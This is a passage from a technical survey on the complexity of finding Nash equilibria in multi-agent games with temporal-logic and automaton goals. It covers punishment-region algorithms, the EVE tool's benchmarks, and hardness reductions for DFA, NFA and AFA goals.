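The theorem is still true, and giving the agent the goal $\neg\varphi_0$ repairs the proof. In any solution $\varphi_0$ holds, so the agent misses its goal, and by the equilibrium condition no other strategy achieves it. The system's strategy must then satisfy $\varphi_0$ against every sequence of inputs, which means that $\varphi_0$ is realizable. Conversely, if the system can enforce $\varphi_0$, no strategy of the agent achieves its goal, so any profile in which the system enforces $\varphi_0$ is an equilibrium. The goal "true" does work for the variant in which the system must succeed in every equilibrium, and Kupferman and colleagues use it there.

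The repaired proof needs only two agents with directly opposed goals. Such agents have no reason to cooperate, so the 2EXPTIME lower bound is that of synthesis against a hostile environment. Finding an equilibrium is no harder than synthesis only in the sense that both problems are in the same complexity class. If synthesis takes $2^{2^n}$ steps and finding an equilibrium among $k$ agents takes $2^{k \cdot 2^n}$, both are in 2EXPTIME, even though the second number is the $k$-th power of the first.

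### Iterated Boolean games and rational verification

In the full version of their paper, Gutierrez and colleagues reduce E-Nash, the question of whether a property $\varphi$ holds on some equilibrium run, to rational synthesis. They add a system that has $\varphi$ as its goal but controls no variables, so a solution exists exactly if the other agents have an equilibrium whose run satisfies $\varphi$. A-Nash is the question of whether $\varphi$ holds on every equilibrium run. Its answer is "yes" exactly if the answer to E-Nash for $\neg\varphi$ is "no", so in a game without equilibria it is "yes" for every $\varphi$.

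Non-emptiness, the question of whether any equilibrium exists, is E-Nash with the property "true". Its lower bound needs more care, because the two-party game with goals $\varphi_0$ and $\neg\varphi_0$ also has an equilibrium when the environment can force $\neg\varphi_0$. Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, remove unwanted equilibria with two extra agents, each controlling one new variable, $r$ and $s$. Their goals are

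$$\varphi \vee (r \leftrightarrow s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varphi \vee \neg(r \leftrightarrow s).$$

If $\varphi$ holds, both agents meet their goals. If it fails, exactly one of them does, depending on whether $r$ and $s$ agree at the first step, and the other could have met its goal by flipping its variable at that step. So no profile on which $\varphi$ fails is an equilibrium. For example, if we add these two agents to the running example, with $\varphi$ expressing that Agent 1 meets its goal and Agent 0 does not, the new game has no equilibrium.

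Gao and colleagues use the same pair of agents to translate systems with restricted moves, written as short programs, into iterated Boolean games of polynomial size. They write each system's rules into the agents' goals, and the two extra agents ensure that an equilibrium run obeys the rules. Because LTL goals can express these rules, restricting the moves does not change the complexity class.

With a single agent, rational verification is in PSPACE, because the agent has nobody to respond to and the problem reduces to searching for a suitable run. With two or more agents, it is 2EXPTIME-complete. These bounds assume that every agent has perfect information. With imperfect information and more than two agents, the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable.

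For two agents with goals $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$, Gao and colleagues list conditions that together cover every way an equilibrium can arise. Each possible set of winners has its own condition:

| Winners | An equilibrium exists exactly if |
|---|---|
| both | some run satisfies $\gamma_0 \wedge \gamma_1$ |
| neither | Agent 0 can make $\gamma_1$ fail on every run, and Agent 1 can make $\gamma_0$ fail on every run |
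| only Agent 0 | Agent 0 has a strategy under which $\gamma_1$ fails on every run and $\gamma_0$ holds on at least one |
| only Agent 1 | Agent 1 has a strategy under which $\gamma_0$ fails on every run and $\gamma_1$ holds on at least one |

When both agents win, neither has a reason to deviate, so the condition is ordinary satisfiability. Otherwise, some agent needs a strategy that prevents a losing agent from satisfying its goal, whatever the losing agent does.

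### A run and a threat for each loser

The tree automata hide this structure. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, use it directly in an algorithm that needs only parity games and a search for a run:

1. Translate each goal into a deterministic parity automaton, and run all the automata alongside the system. A state of this product consists of a system state and the current state of every automaton, so each agent's goal becomes a parity condition on the product.
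2. Choose a set $W$ of winners. For each loser $j$, compute its punishment region, the set of product states from which the other agents, acting together, can keep $j$ from its goal. This is a two-player parity game between $j$ and everybody else.
3. Delete every state outside the punishment region of some loser. Delete also every joint action from which some loser could leave its region by changing only its own part.
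4. Search what remains for a run that satisfies the goals of all agents in $W$. If there is one, a $W$-equilibrium exists. If not, try the next $W$.

In the parity game of step 2, the coalition chooses its actions first and $j$ responds. In the actual system all agents move simultaneously, but $j$ chooses its deviation while the others' strategies are fixed, so it can act as if it had seen their next actions.

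The running example shows why step 3 must delete actions as well as states. Let $W = \{1\}$, so that Agent 0 is the loser. Every state reached before $p$ and $q$ have been on together belongs to Agent 0's punishment region, because Agent 1 can still defeat Agent 0 by keeping $q$ off forever. A run on which $q$ is on once while $p$ is off never leaves this region, but Agent 0 could have met its goal by switching $p$ on at that step. Step 3 therefore deletes this joint action, which removes every run on which Agent 1 succeeds.

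To see that the algorithm is correct, suppose first that there is an equilibrium with winners $W$, and consider its run. If some loser $j$ could leave its punishment region by changing one action, then from the new state no strategies of the other agents, including those in the profile, could keep $j$ from achieving its goal. Agent $j$ would therefore have a successful deviation, which contradicts the equilibrium. So the run remains after step 3, and the search finds it or another run that meets the same conditions.

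Now suppose the search finds a run. Each agent plays its part of this run until some loser $j$ deviates, and from then on all the others punish $j$. The deviation leads to a state in $j$'s punishment region, so the others can prevent $j$ from achieving its goal. The steps before the deviation cannot change this, because a parity condition depends only on what happens infinitely often. No loser can gain by deviating, and the winners already achieve their goals, so the profile is an equilibrium.

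The proof also constructs the strategies. The search can always return a run that ends in a repeating block, and a winning strategy in a parity game can depend only on the current state. An agent's transducer therefore only has to remember the product state, the position on the run and which agent deviated, if any.

### Where the exponentials enter

Let $N$ be the number of product states, $S$ the number of system states, $k$ the number of agents and $|\gamma_i|$ the length of agent $i$'s goal. Ignoring constants in the exponents,

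$$N = S \cdot 2^{2^{|\gamma_1|}} \cdots 2^{2^{|\gamma_k|}}.$$

Both exponentials of the 2EXPTIME bound come from step 1, the translation into deterministic automata. Gutierrez and colleagues bound the total time by

$$2^k \cdot k \cdot \left( N^2 \cdot N^{\,2^{|\gamma_1|} + \dots + 2^{|\gamma_k|}} + N \right).$$

The factor $2^k$ counts the sets $W$, and disappears if the input specifies $W$. The large exponent comes from the choice of parity-game algorithm. With the quasi-polynomial algorithm of 2017, the exponent would grow only linearly with the length of the goals. The last $N$ comes from the search for a run. For fixed goals the time is polynomial in the size of the system, and it is singly exponential in the number of agents.

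A long goal can increase the number of system states far more than additional agents do. Ten agents whose goals have two-state automata multiply that number by 1,024, while one agent whose goal is the repeated-block condition from the previous section, with five-bit blocks, multiplies it by more than four billion.

The method also makes more automata deterministic than necessary. Only the losers' goals appear in a game against an opponent. The winners' goals matter only in step 4, which searches for a single run, so nondeterministic automata suffice for them. For a fixed $W$, we could therefore use automata of singly exponential size for the winners, and the second exponential would appear only if some agent loses. If $W$ contains every agent of an iterated Boolean game, an equilibrium with these winners exists exactly if the conjunction of the goals is satisfiable, which we can decide with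 polynomial memory.

### The EVE tool

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented this algorithm in a Python program called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. EVE takes a system written in a small programming language, where each agent is a module with rules for setting its variables, and an LTL goal for each module. It can decide whether an equilibrium exists, solve E-Nash and A-Nash, and output the strategies. It uses two existing tools, LTL2BA to translate formulas into nondeterministic automata and PGSolver to solve the parity games. It computes each agent's punishment region once and reuses it for every $W$, so it solves one parity game per agent.

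They compared it with two other tools. PRALINE computes equilibria by solving a single two-player game whose size is exponential in the number of agents. It does not accept LTL goals, so they converted the goals and counted the conversion in its running time. MCMAS is a model checker for strategy logic, which can express that an equilibrium exists, but it considers only strategies that depend only on the current state.

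The first experiment used two protocols from distributed computing. In the gossip protocol, each agent manages a copy of some data and either serves clients or exchanges updates with the other managers. Its goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. In the replica control protocol, agents take turns requesting access to a data item while the others vote, and each agent's goal is to have its request granted infinitely often. The times below, in seconds, are for deciding whether an equilibrium exists. A dash means the tool did not finish within two hours.

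| Agents | Gossip: states | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS | Replica: states | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.30 | 10.06 | – | 6 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,728.73 |
| 6 | 64 | 16.63 | 255.02 | – | 7 | 5.87 | 94.39 | – |
| 7 | 128 | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | – | 8 | 32.84 | 2,159.88 | – |
| 8 | 256 | 4,697.49 | – | – | 9 | 166.60 | – | – |

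Adding agents made every tool much slower. In the gossip protocol, every agent's goal is "infinitely often, exchange updates", and its length does not change when agents join. Longer goals therefore cannot be the reason EVE took over 2,000 times as long with eight agents as with five. In replica control, even the number of states hardly changes, but the number of transitions grows from 48 with four agents to 1,280 with eight, because each combination of votes is a separate joint action.

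EVE's lead was even larger on E-Nash and A-Nash. With four gossiping agents, it answered E-Nash in 3.5 seconds, while PRALINE took 548 and MCMAS took 3,258. Part of this gap arises because PRALINE and MCMAS do not support these questions directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues gave them the version with two extra agents, and each extra agent adds a lot of running time. The times in the table are a fairer comparison, at least between EVE and PRALINE.

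### Growing the system, growing the formula

A second experiment kept three agents with fixed goals and increased the number of states in the system. On one family of systems, EVE took 0.75 seconds with 5 states and 656 seconds with 50, so the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of states. PRALINE took 790 seconds on the largest system, and MCMAS exceeded its one-hour limit from 17 states on.

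The tools also disagreed about whether systems in this family have an equilibrium. EVE found one in every system, PRALINE found none, and MCMAS found none in the cases where it finished. They disagreed because EVE's strategies can depend on the other agents' actions, whereas those of the other two tools depend only on the states. If deviations by two different agents lead to the same state, a strategy based only on states cannot punish the right agent. In an iterated Boolean game the state is the agents' latest decision, so the two kinds of strategy coincide, but in general systems the punishment argument requires strategies that can depend on actions.

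Because its strategies read actions, EVE also gives the same answer for any two bisimilar systems. Two systems are bisimilar if they match each other step by step, with the same labels and the same effects of joint actions, so no temporal formula can distinguish them. If strategies read only states, one of two bisimilar systems can have an equilibrium while the other has none.

On a related family, all three tools should have found an equilibrium. MCMAS found one with 6 and 9 states but reported none with 12. An equilibrium still existed there, but it required strategies with memory.

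In the third experiment, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with random obstacles, and each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner. Gutierrez and colleagues asked whether an equilibrium exists, and whether there is one in which the robots never collide. They averaged the times over five random grids of each size.

| Grid | System states | Product states | Existence (s) | Without collision (s) |
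|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 156 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 5 × 5 | 94 | 376 | 4.73 | 22.51 |
| 6 × 6 | 155 | 619 | 9.53 | 32.32 |
| 7 × 7 | 228 | 909 | 17.69 | 48.90 |

The product has about four times as many states as the system on every grid, because an automaton for "eventually reach the corner" needs only two states, one for before and one for after, and there are two such automata. The doubly exponential growth with goal length, which dominates the theoretical bound, doesn't occur in these tests. The tests show how EVE handles more agents and larger systems, but very little about difficult goals.

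The formulas still noticeably affected the running time. From the 4 × 4 grid to the 5 × 5 grid, the time for the collision question rose fourteenfold, while the time for existence rose fivefold. A coordinate needs two bits on the smaller grid and three on the larger, so the formula that compares the robots' positions gets longer, and Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the jump to building its automaton. The finished automaton needs only two states, "no collision yet" and "collision", but the number of possible settings of the position variables that the construction must handle rises from 256 to 4,096.

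They identify the translation of goals and system into a parity game as the bottleneck, and report that everything after it is much faster. Gao and colleagues also found that the form of the goals mattered when they ran MCMAS on two-agent games. Within ten minutes, it could handle systems of a few dozen states for most kinds of goal, but up to 10,000 states if "next" was the only temporal operator.

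For the collision question, EVE could use a nondeterministic automaton for the property and skip the step that makes it deterministic. This is because no agent plays against the property in an E-Nash question, and the property only restricts the run that step 4 looks for.

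## Goals on finite runs, given as formulas or as automata

An agent with a goal on finite runs either meets it at some step or never does. The other agents need only avoid certain states forever to keep it from its goal, which is simpler than winning a parity game. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is still as hard as with LTL when the goals are formulas. When the goals are automata, the complexity depends on the kind of automaton, and comparing the kinds shows where the complexity of the formula version comes from.

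### Equilibria with LDLf goals

*Iterated Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2017) gives an algorithm that decides in doubly exponential time whether an iterated Boolean game with LDLf goals has a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that equilibria produce, then tests whether the automaton accepts any run.

1. For each winner, take a nondeterministic automaton for the goal and let its accepting states loop forever. The result reads infinite runs and accepts those on which some prefix satisfies the goal.
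2. For each loser $j$, build an automaton that accepts the runs on which no prefix satisfies $j$'s goal. Negating the formula would not achieve this, because different prefixes of one run can satisfy a formula and its negation. The algorithm instead takes an alternating automaton for the goal and dualizes it, exchanging "and" with "or" and reversing the acceptance condition. The dual accepts exactly the runs that the original rejects.
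3. Convert this into an automaton on infinite trees. A tree here contains all the runs that can occur when the other agents follow fixed strategies and $j$ plays as it likes. The automaton accepts a tree if every branch keeps $j$ from its goal, so each accepted tree is a strategy for punishing $j$.
4. Convert the tree automaton back into one that reads runs, and accepts a run if it is a branch of some accepted tree.
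5. Intersect the automata of all winners and losers.

The automaton for the whole game is the union of the results over all sets $W$. The tree automata of step 3 have doubly exponential size in the length of the goal, and the later steps keep the size doubly exponential. These automata use the Rabin condition, which is related to the parity condition. It lists pairs of state sets, and a run satisfies it if, for some pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

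Every run that the final automaton accepts comes from an equilibrium, by the same punishment argument as for LTL goals. The run is a branch of each loser's tree, so the machine for punishing $j$ prescribes the same actions as the run until $j$ deviates. The punishing machines can therefore operate from the start.

One more intersection solves E-Nash and A-Nash in the same time, using an automaton for the property $\varphi$ for E-Nash and one for $\neg\varphi$ for A-Nash. The construction also adapts, within the same time bound, to strong Nash equilibria, which take into account joint deviations by groups of agents. In the longer 2020 version, Gutierrez and colleagues cover systems that restrict the agents' moves, such as one that forces an agent to toggle its variable at every step. They add an intersection with an automaton that accepts only the legal runs, and the bound remains 2EXPTIME.

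They prove their lower bound for a slightly larger goal language, in which a formula begins with "some prefix satisfies" or "every prefix satisfies". They reduce LDLf synthesis for a formula $\varphi$ to a game with four agents. The system's goal is that some prefix satisfies $\varphi$, and the environment's is that every prefix satisfies $\neg\varphi$. The other two agents, the pair with the variables $r$ and $s$ from the previous section, remove every equilibrium on which $\varphi$ fails. The reduction needs the larger language because no finite prefix can establish that the environment has achieved its goal. Neither paper determines whether plain LDLf goals are equally hard.

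### A safety game for each loser

The algorithm above both translates the goals and reasons about the agents who hold them. *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2021) separates these tasks by taking the goals as DFAs in the input. Algorithms for finite-run logics generally convert goals to DFAs anyway, so this removes only the translation.

They use a slight generalisation of iterated Boolean games in which agent $i$ chooses from any finite set $\Sigma_i$ of actions instead of setting variables. A joint action is an element of $\Sigma = \Sigma_0 \times \dots \times \Sigma_{k-1}$, and the goal automaton of agent $j$ reads one joint action per step. The notation $\alpha[-j]$ denotes the joint action $\alpha$ without $j$'s component.

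For each loser $j$, the algorithm solves a two-player game on the states of $j$'s goal automaton, with transition function $\delta_j$ and accepting states $F_j$. A round at state $q$ has three parts:

1. The coalition of all other agents commits to a joint action $\alpha$, which includes a suggested action for $j$.
2. Agent $j$ may replace its own component. The result is some $\beta$ with $\beta[-j] = \alpha[-j]$.
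3. The automaton reads $\beta$ and moves to $\delta_j(q,\beta)$.

The coalition loses if the automaton ever reaches $F_j$, so this is a safety game. As in the parity games of the previous section, $j$ may choose after seeing the others' actions.

To solve the game, compute the attractor $\mathrm{Lost}$ of $F_j$, as for reachability games. A state $q$ joins it if each commitment has a reply that leads into it:

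$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\quad \beta[-j] = \alpha[-j]\ \text{ and }\ \delta_j(q,\beta) \in \mathrm{Lost}.$$

The states outside the attractor are safe. A joint action $\alpha$ is safe for $j$ at $q$ if no replacement of $j$'s component leads into $\mathrm{Lost}$. Every safe state has at least one safe joint action, and the coalition keeps $j$ from its goal forever by always committing to one. The game has at most $|Q_j|(|\Sigma|+1)$ positions, where $Q_j$ is the set of states of $j$'s automaton, and computing the attractor takes time linear in the number of edges.

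Each game uses a single goal automaton, whereas the LTL algorithm of the previous section computed its punishment regions on a product of all the goal automata. One automaton is enough because the one component in which the actual joint action $\beta$ differs from the prescribed $\alpha$ shows who deviated. After a deviation by $j$, the other agents only have to defeat $j$'s goal. The game sizes add instead of multiplying, so solving all the games takes polynomial time.

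### The pruned automaton

The algorithm still has to find a run on which exactly the agents in $W$ win. It builds a Büchi automaton $A_W$ that tracks all the goals at once. A state has the form $\langle q_0, \dots, q_{k-1}, U \rangle$, where $q_i$ is the current state of agent $i$'s goal automaton and $U$ is the set of winners who have not yet met their goals. Initially $U = W$, and a winner leaves $U$ when its automaton accepts. $A_W$ has no transition on which a loser's automaton would accept, so the run gets stuck there. The accepting states are those with $U = \emptyset$. Since $U$ never grows, $A_W$ accepts exactly the infinite words on which all agents in $W$, and no others, meet their goals.

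Pruning adds the condition that no loser can gain by deviating. The pruned automaton $A'_W$ keeps a state only if $q_j$ is safe for every loser $j$, and keeps a transition on $\alpha$ only if $\alpha$ is safe for every loser at the current state. A $W$-equilibrium exists if and only if $A'_W$ accepts some word. The proof uses the punishment argument from the previous section, with safety games in place of parity games.

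This search is still needed after solving the separate games, because one joint action must be safe against all losers at once. Suppose a third agent controls a variable $r$, Agent 0 wants "eventually $r$", and Agent 1 wants "eventually not $r$". The third agent can defeat Agent 0 by keeping $r$ off, and Agent 1 by keeping it on. Both initial states are therefore safe, but no joint action is safe against both losers, so there is no equilibrium in which both lose.

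If every goal automaton has $m$ states, $A'_W$ has up to $m^k \cdot 2^k$ states. For twenty agents with two-state goal automata, that is up to about a trillion states, but each can be written in 40 bits. The algorithm guesses a path to a state with $U = \emptyset$, stores that state, and guesses a cycle back to it, holding only a few states in memory at a time. Realizability with DFA goals is therefore in PSPACE.

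### The running example for all four sets of winners

In the running example, Agent 0 controls $p$ and wants a step with both variables on, and Agent 1 controls $q$ and wants a step with $q$ on and $p$ off. We write a joint action as two digits, first $p$ and then $q$, so 10 means "$p$ on, $q$ off". Each goal automaton has a waiting state and an accepting state. Agent 0's automaton accepts at the first 11, and Agent 1's at the first 01.

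- If Agent 0 is a loser, the coalition consists of Agent 1. Committing to $q$ on is unsafe, because Agent 0 can choose $p$ on and produce 11. Committing to $q$ off is safe whatever Agent 0 does. The safe joint actions are 10 and 00.
- If Agent 1 is a loser, the coalition consists of Agent 0. Committing to $p$ off is unsafe, because Agent 1 can produce 01. The safe joint actions are 11 and 10.

Both waiting states are safe, since each has a safe commitment. The four pruned automata then give these answers:

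| $W$ | Joint actions that are safe for every loser | A word that $A'_W$ accepts | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | 10 | 10 forever | yes |
| $\{0\}$ | 11, 10 | 11 forever | yes |
| $\{1\}$ | 10, 00 | none | no |
| $\{0,1\}$ | all four | 11 once, then 01 forever | yes |

For $W = \{1\}$, Agent 1 can leave $U$ only at a step with 01, and pruning has deleted that action, as the LTL algorithm also did. If Agent 0's goal were "eventually $p$", its waiting state would be unsafe. The pruned automaton would then have no initial state for any $W$ without Agent 0. This is correct because nobody can prevent Agent 0 from switching $p$ on.

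### Why DFA goals are PSPACE-hard

The matching lower bound is by reduction from DFA intersection, the problem of deciding whether $k$ given DFAs over the same alphabet all accept some common word. Rajasekaran and Vardi create one agent for each DFA. Agent 0 chooses the letters, every other agent has only one action, and $W$ contains every agent.

The reduction cannot use the DFAs themselves as goals, because an agent's goal is met as soon as its automaton accepts any prefix of the run. One automaton might accept exactly the words of length one and another exactly the words of length two. Every run then meets both goals, although no word belongs to both languages. The reduction therefore adds an end marker to the alphabet. When a modified automaton reads the marker, it moves permanently to an accepting state if the original automaton accepts the word so far, and to a rejecting state otherwise.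 All $k$ goals can be met only if the word before the first marker belongs to all $k$ languages.

No agent loses in this game, so the equilibrium condition excludes nothing, and only Agent 0 has a choice. All the difficulty is in finding one run that satisfies many goals together. For any fixed number of agents, the product automaton has polynomial size and the problem, including the safety games, is in PTIME. The PSPACE bound therefore comes from the number of goals that the algorithm has to track at once.

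This proof uses agents with a single action, although every agent is usually assumed to have at least two. This matters because the reduction fails for agents with two actions if the input lists the goal automata as full tables. With $k$ such agents there are at least $2^k$ joint actions, so a table has at least $2^k$ entries, and $k$ is at most the logarithm of the input length $n$. A product of $k$ automata then has at most about $n^{\log n}$ states, and the algorithm above takes only quasi-polynomial time. If the problem were PSPACE-hard in this form, every problem in PSPACE would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which almost nobody expects.

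Rajasekaran and Vardi (2022) use bounded-channel automata to avoid oversized transition tables. Each such automaton has a fixed proper subset $I$ of the agents, and from any given state, the next state depends only on the actions of the agents in $I$. The table therefore needs only one column for each combination of those agents' actions. In a game with twenty agents and two actions each, a full table for "eventually $p$ and $q$" has 2,097,152 entries, while a bounded-channel table for the two relevant agents has 8.

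This representation also repairs the hardness proof. If every agent other than Agent 0 has a second action and all goal automata read only Agent 0, the additional actions have no effect and take almost no space to write down. The upper bound still holds, because the safety games shrink along with the tables and the search can write down a joint action one agent at a time. Bounded-channel goals are arguably more realistic, since an agent's goal rarely depends on what every other agent does. But by 2026, Rajasekaran and Vardi count them among the restricted models whose lower bounds do not automatically carry over to general systems.

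### Nondeterministic automata: one agent computes, the other looks for errors

If the goals are NFAs, the algorithm first makes them deterministic, which turns $n$ states into at most $2^n$. This is necessary because in a safety game played directly on the NFAs, the coalition could contradict the automaton's guesses, as the environment could in LTL synthesis. The safety games now have exponential size and take exponential time to solve. The search for a run still needs only polynomial memory, because a state of the product consists of one set of NFA states per agent. The games therefore dominate the complexity, whereas the search did with DFA goals.

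To prove that exponential time is necessary, Rajasekaran and Vardi reduce from alternating Turing machines whose tape has $n$ cells. These machines solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. As in the hardness proof for LTL synthesis, one party writes out a computation, but here the configurations are only polynomially long.

Agent 0 writes one symbol per step, so a configuration takes $n+1$ steps, one for a separator and one for each cell. The symbol for the cell under the machine's head also includes the machine's state. Agent 1 writes a bit at every step, but the bit matters only when Agent 0 writes the head's cell and the machine is in a universal state, where the rejecting player moves. The bit then determines which of the two possible transitions must follow. In existential states, Agent 0 chooses the transition.

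Agent 0's goal is that the machine's accepting state eventually appears. Agent 1's goal is that the rejecting state appears or that Agent 0 makes a mistake. An NFA of polynomial size can recognise all the possible mistakes:

- The first configuration is not the empty tape with the head in its starting position.
- A separator is missing or in the wrong place.
- A configuration has two heads.
- A cell does not follow from the previous configuration.

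To find a mistake of the last kind, the NFA guesses its position, stores three neighbouring cells and Agent 1's bit, counts $n+1$ steps to the corresponding place in the next configuration, and compares the cell there with what it stored. A DFA cannot guess the position, so it would have to store the whole configuration, which takes exponentially many states.

The machine accepts if and only if the game has an equilibrium with $W = \{0\}$. If the machine accepts, Agent 0 can write a correct accepting computation whatever bits Agent 1 sends, and Agent 1 can never reach its goal. Conversely, suppose the game has an equilibrium in which Agent 1 loses. Agent 1 cannot win by switching strategies, so Agent 0's output contains no mistake and no rejection, whatever bits Agent 1 sends. Every computation of the machine ends in acceptance or rejection, so all of these computations accept.

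This proof needs only two agents and relies entirely on deviations. The primary trace represents one branch of the computation, and the runs on which Agent 1 deviates represent the others. The equilibrium condition forces Agent 0 to represent those other branches correctly. With two agents and DFA goals, the problem would be in PTIME.

### Alternating automata: an opponent with nothing to gain

For AFA goals, both the translated DFAs and the safety games are doubly exponential in size in the worst case. This gives a 2EXPTIME upper bound, which also covers LTLf and LDLf formulas, since they translate into AFAs of about the same size.

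The lower bound comes from a reduction from LTLf realizability. Rajasekaran and Vardi take a formula $\varphi$ and let Agent 0 control the system's variables, with $\varphi$ as its goal. Agent 1 controls the environment's variables and has a goal that no run satisfies. They then ask whether there is an equilibrium with $W = \emptyset$, in which both agents fail.

The opponent, Agent 1, can be given an unattainable goal instead of the goal of preventing $\varphi$, which goals on finite runs cannot express and which led Gutierrez and colleagues to extend their language. Agent 1 then fails whatever it does, so it never has a reason to deviate, and its strategy in an equilibrium can be anything, including one that defeats Agent 0. An equilibrium in which both fail therefore exists exactly if Agent 1 has a strategy against which Agent 0 cannot achieve $\varphi$. Realizability corresponds to there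 being no such equilibrium, so an algorithm that decides whether one exists also decides realizability.

The theorem in the paper is that Agent 0 can enforce $\varphi$ if and only if no such equilibrium exists. If Agent 0 can enforce $\varphi$, then no profile where $\varphi$ fails is an equilibrium, because Agent 0 could switch to the strategy that enforces it. The published argument for the converse proves this same implication in a different form, and the converse is false when moves are simultaneous. For example, let $\varphi$ be "$p$ and $q$ have the same value at the first step", where Agent 0 controls $p$ and Agent 1 controls $q$. Agent 0 cannot enforce this because it does not know what Agent 1 will do. But there is no equilibrium in which Agent 0 fails, since it could switch $p$ to match $q$ while Agent 1's strategy stays fixed.

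An agent that deviates from a given profile effectively sees the others' current actions, so the equivalence is correct for the version of realizability in which the system sees the environment's current move before choosing its own. One side always has a winning strategy in this version, so if Agent 1 has none, Agent 0 has one. This version is also just as hard as the simultaneous one. We can change a formula for simultaneous moves so that it refers to each input one step later. By the time the system sees an input, it has already made the choice that the formula compares with it. With this correction, realizability for AFA goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, as Rajasekaran and Vardi state.

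The LDLf papers left open whether the problem is also 2EXPTIME-hard for plain LDLf goals when the input contains no set $W$, which we can now answer. Asking whether the two-agent game above has any equilibrium would not help, because the agents could cooperate to make $\varphi$ true, and then neither could improve. Adding a pair of agents with variables $r$ and $s$ can again stop such outcomes from being equilibria, once we adapt the pair's goals to finite runs.

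Agent 0 gets one more variable, *end*, and a new goal $\psi$, which holds on a prefix exactly when the prefix satisfies $\varphi$ and *end* is true for the first time at its last step. A run therefore has at most one prefix that satisfies $\psi$. Two further agents control new variables $r$ and $s$. One wants a prefix that satisfies $\psi$ and has $r = s$ at its last step, and the other wants the same but with $r \neq s$.

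If $\psi$ holds on some prefix, one of the two new agents fails but could have succeeded by flipping its variable at the last step of that prefix, so no equilibrium run satisfies $\psi$. In any equilibrium, then, Agent 0 fails and cannot succeed by changing its strategy, so Agent 1 has a strategy that prevents $\psi$. Conversely, any such strategy gives an equilibrium in which every agent fails. Agent 0 can enforce $\psi$ if and only if it can enforce $\varphi$, because it sees when $\varphi$ has come true and can then switch *end* on. The game therefore has an equilibrium if and only if Agent 0 cannot enforce $\varphi$. All four goals are ordinary LTLf formulas about as long as $\varphi$, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf or LDLf goals, without extending the language.

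### How much of the bound comes from the goals

The three hardness proofs use different numbers of agents, and deviations matter in two of them.

| Goals | Realizability | Agents in the hardness proof | $W$ | Whose deviations matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | PSPACE-complete | one per automaton | everybody | nobody's |
| NFA | EXPTIME-complete | 2 | $\{0\}$ | Agent 1's |
| AFA | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2 | $\emptyset$ | Agent 0's |

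In 2021, Rajasekaran and Vardi concluded that the translation of the formulas "completely dominated" the strategic reasoning in the LDLf algorithm. In 2026 they made the stronger claim that the 2EXPTIME bound is "completely driven by the complexity of reasoning about LDLf". They give this as a reason for studying agents whose only goal is to reach certain states.

The results with DFA goals support this. The LDLf algorithm is doubly exponential because it constructs deterministic automata from the formulas. When the input already contains these automata, the rest of the algorithm needs only polynomial space, and the games against the deviating agents can be solved in polynomial time.

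But most reasoning about a single LDLf formula takes far less than doubly exponential time. Satisfiability, for example, is PSPACE-complete. As with LTL goals, polynomial space is enough to find an equilibrium in which everybody wins, even when the goals are AFAs. The doubly exponential translation is needed only when some agent must lose.

The complexity of realizability therefore depends on three things: how succinct the goals are, whether anybody loses, and how many agents there are.

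| | DFA goals | NFA goals | AFA goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, both win | PTIME | PTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| Two agents, any $W$ | PTIME | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Any number of agents, all win | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of agents, any $W$ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The entries for many agents assume bounded-channel goals, so that the tables stay small. Going from two agents to many does not change the last two columns when some agents may lose. Going from "all win" to "any $W$" does not change the DFA column, but it adds one exponential for NFAs and more for AFAs. A 2EXPTIME bound thus requires both succinct goals and an opponent.

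The 2026 judgement is accurate if "reasoning about LDLf" includes synthesis against a hostile environment, which is already 2EXPTIME-complete for one system with one goal. Rajasekaran and Vardi seem to mean this, since they note that such goals are computationally demanding even outside multi-agent systems. In that case, equilibria among many agents do not raise the complexity class. Interaction still contributes to the difficulty, because the hard part of the problem is a game between two sides with incompatible aims.

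Gutierrez and colleagues also obtained two results that keep LDLf goals but weaken the strategies. A myopic strategy plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever the others do. All the equilibria we found by hand for the running example use such strategies, but the auction equilibrium does not, because a bidder in it threatens to bid forever. If every agent must be myopic, an equilibrium with winners $W$ is a run that satisfies the winners' goals and on which no loser $j$ could meet its goal by choosing a different sequence for its own variables. Gutierrez and colleagues write this condition as a formula over sequences whose quantifiers switch only once, from "there exists" to "for all". Such a formula can be decided in exponential memory, so the problem is in EXPSPACE, a class between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME.

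The other restriction is to memoryless strategies, which depend only on the latest state. Such a strategy is a table with one row per state, and there are exponentially many states, so an algorithm with exponential memory can write down a whole profile and check whether it is an equilibrium. This also gives an EXPSPACE bound, whereas the general automata construction still takes doubly exponential time when adapted to memoryless strategies. So with the same goals, algorithms can avoid the doubly exponential game when agents cannot respond freely to the history. These bounds do not prove that reacting to other agents makes the problem harder, because nobody has proved that EXPSPACE is smaller than 2EXPTIME.

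## Simpler goals on infinite runs

LTL goals can require a lot of computation because some formulas need deterministic automata of doubly exponential size. Goals that need only small deterministic automata should require much less, even with infinite runs and many agents. Researchers have tried formulas of a restricted form and conditions that refer directly to the states of the system.

### GR(1) goals

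General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is the set of LTL formulas of the form

$$(\mathbf{GF}\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\psi_m) \rightarrow (\mathbf{GF}\theta_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\theta_n),$$

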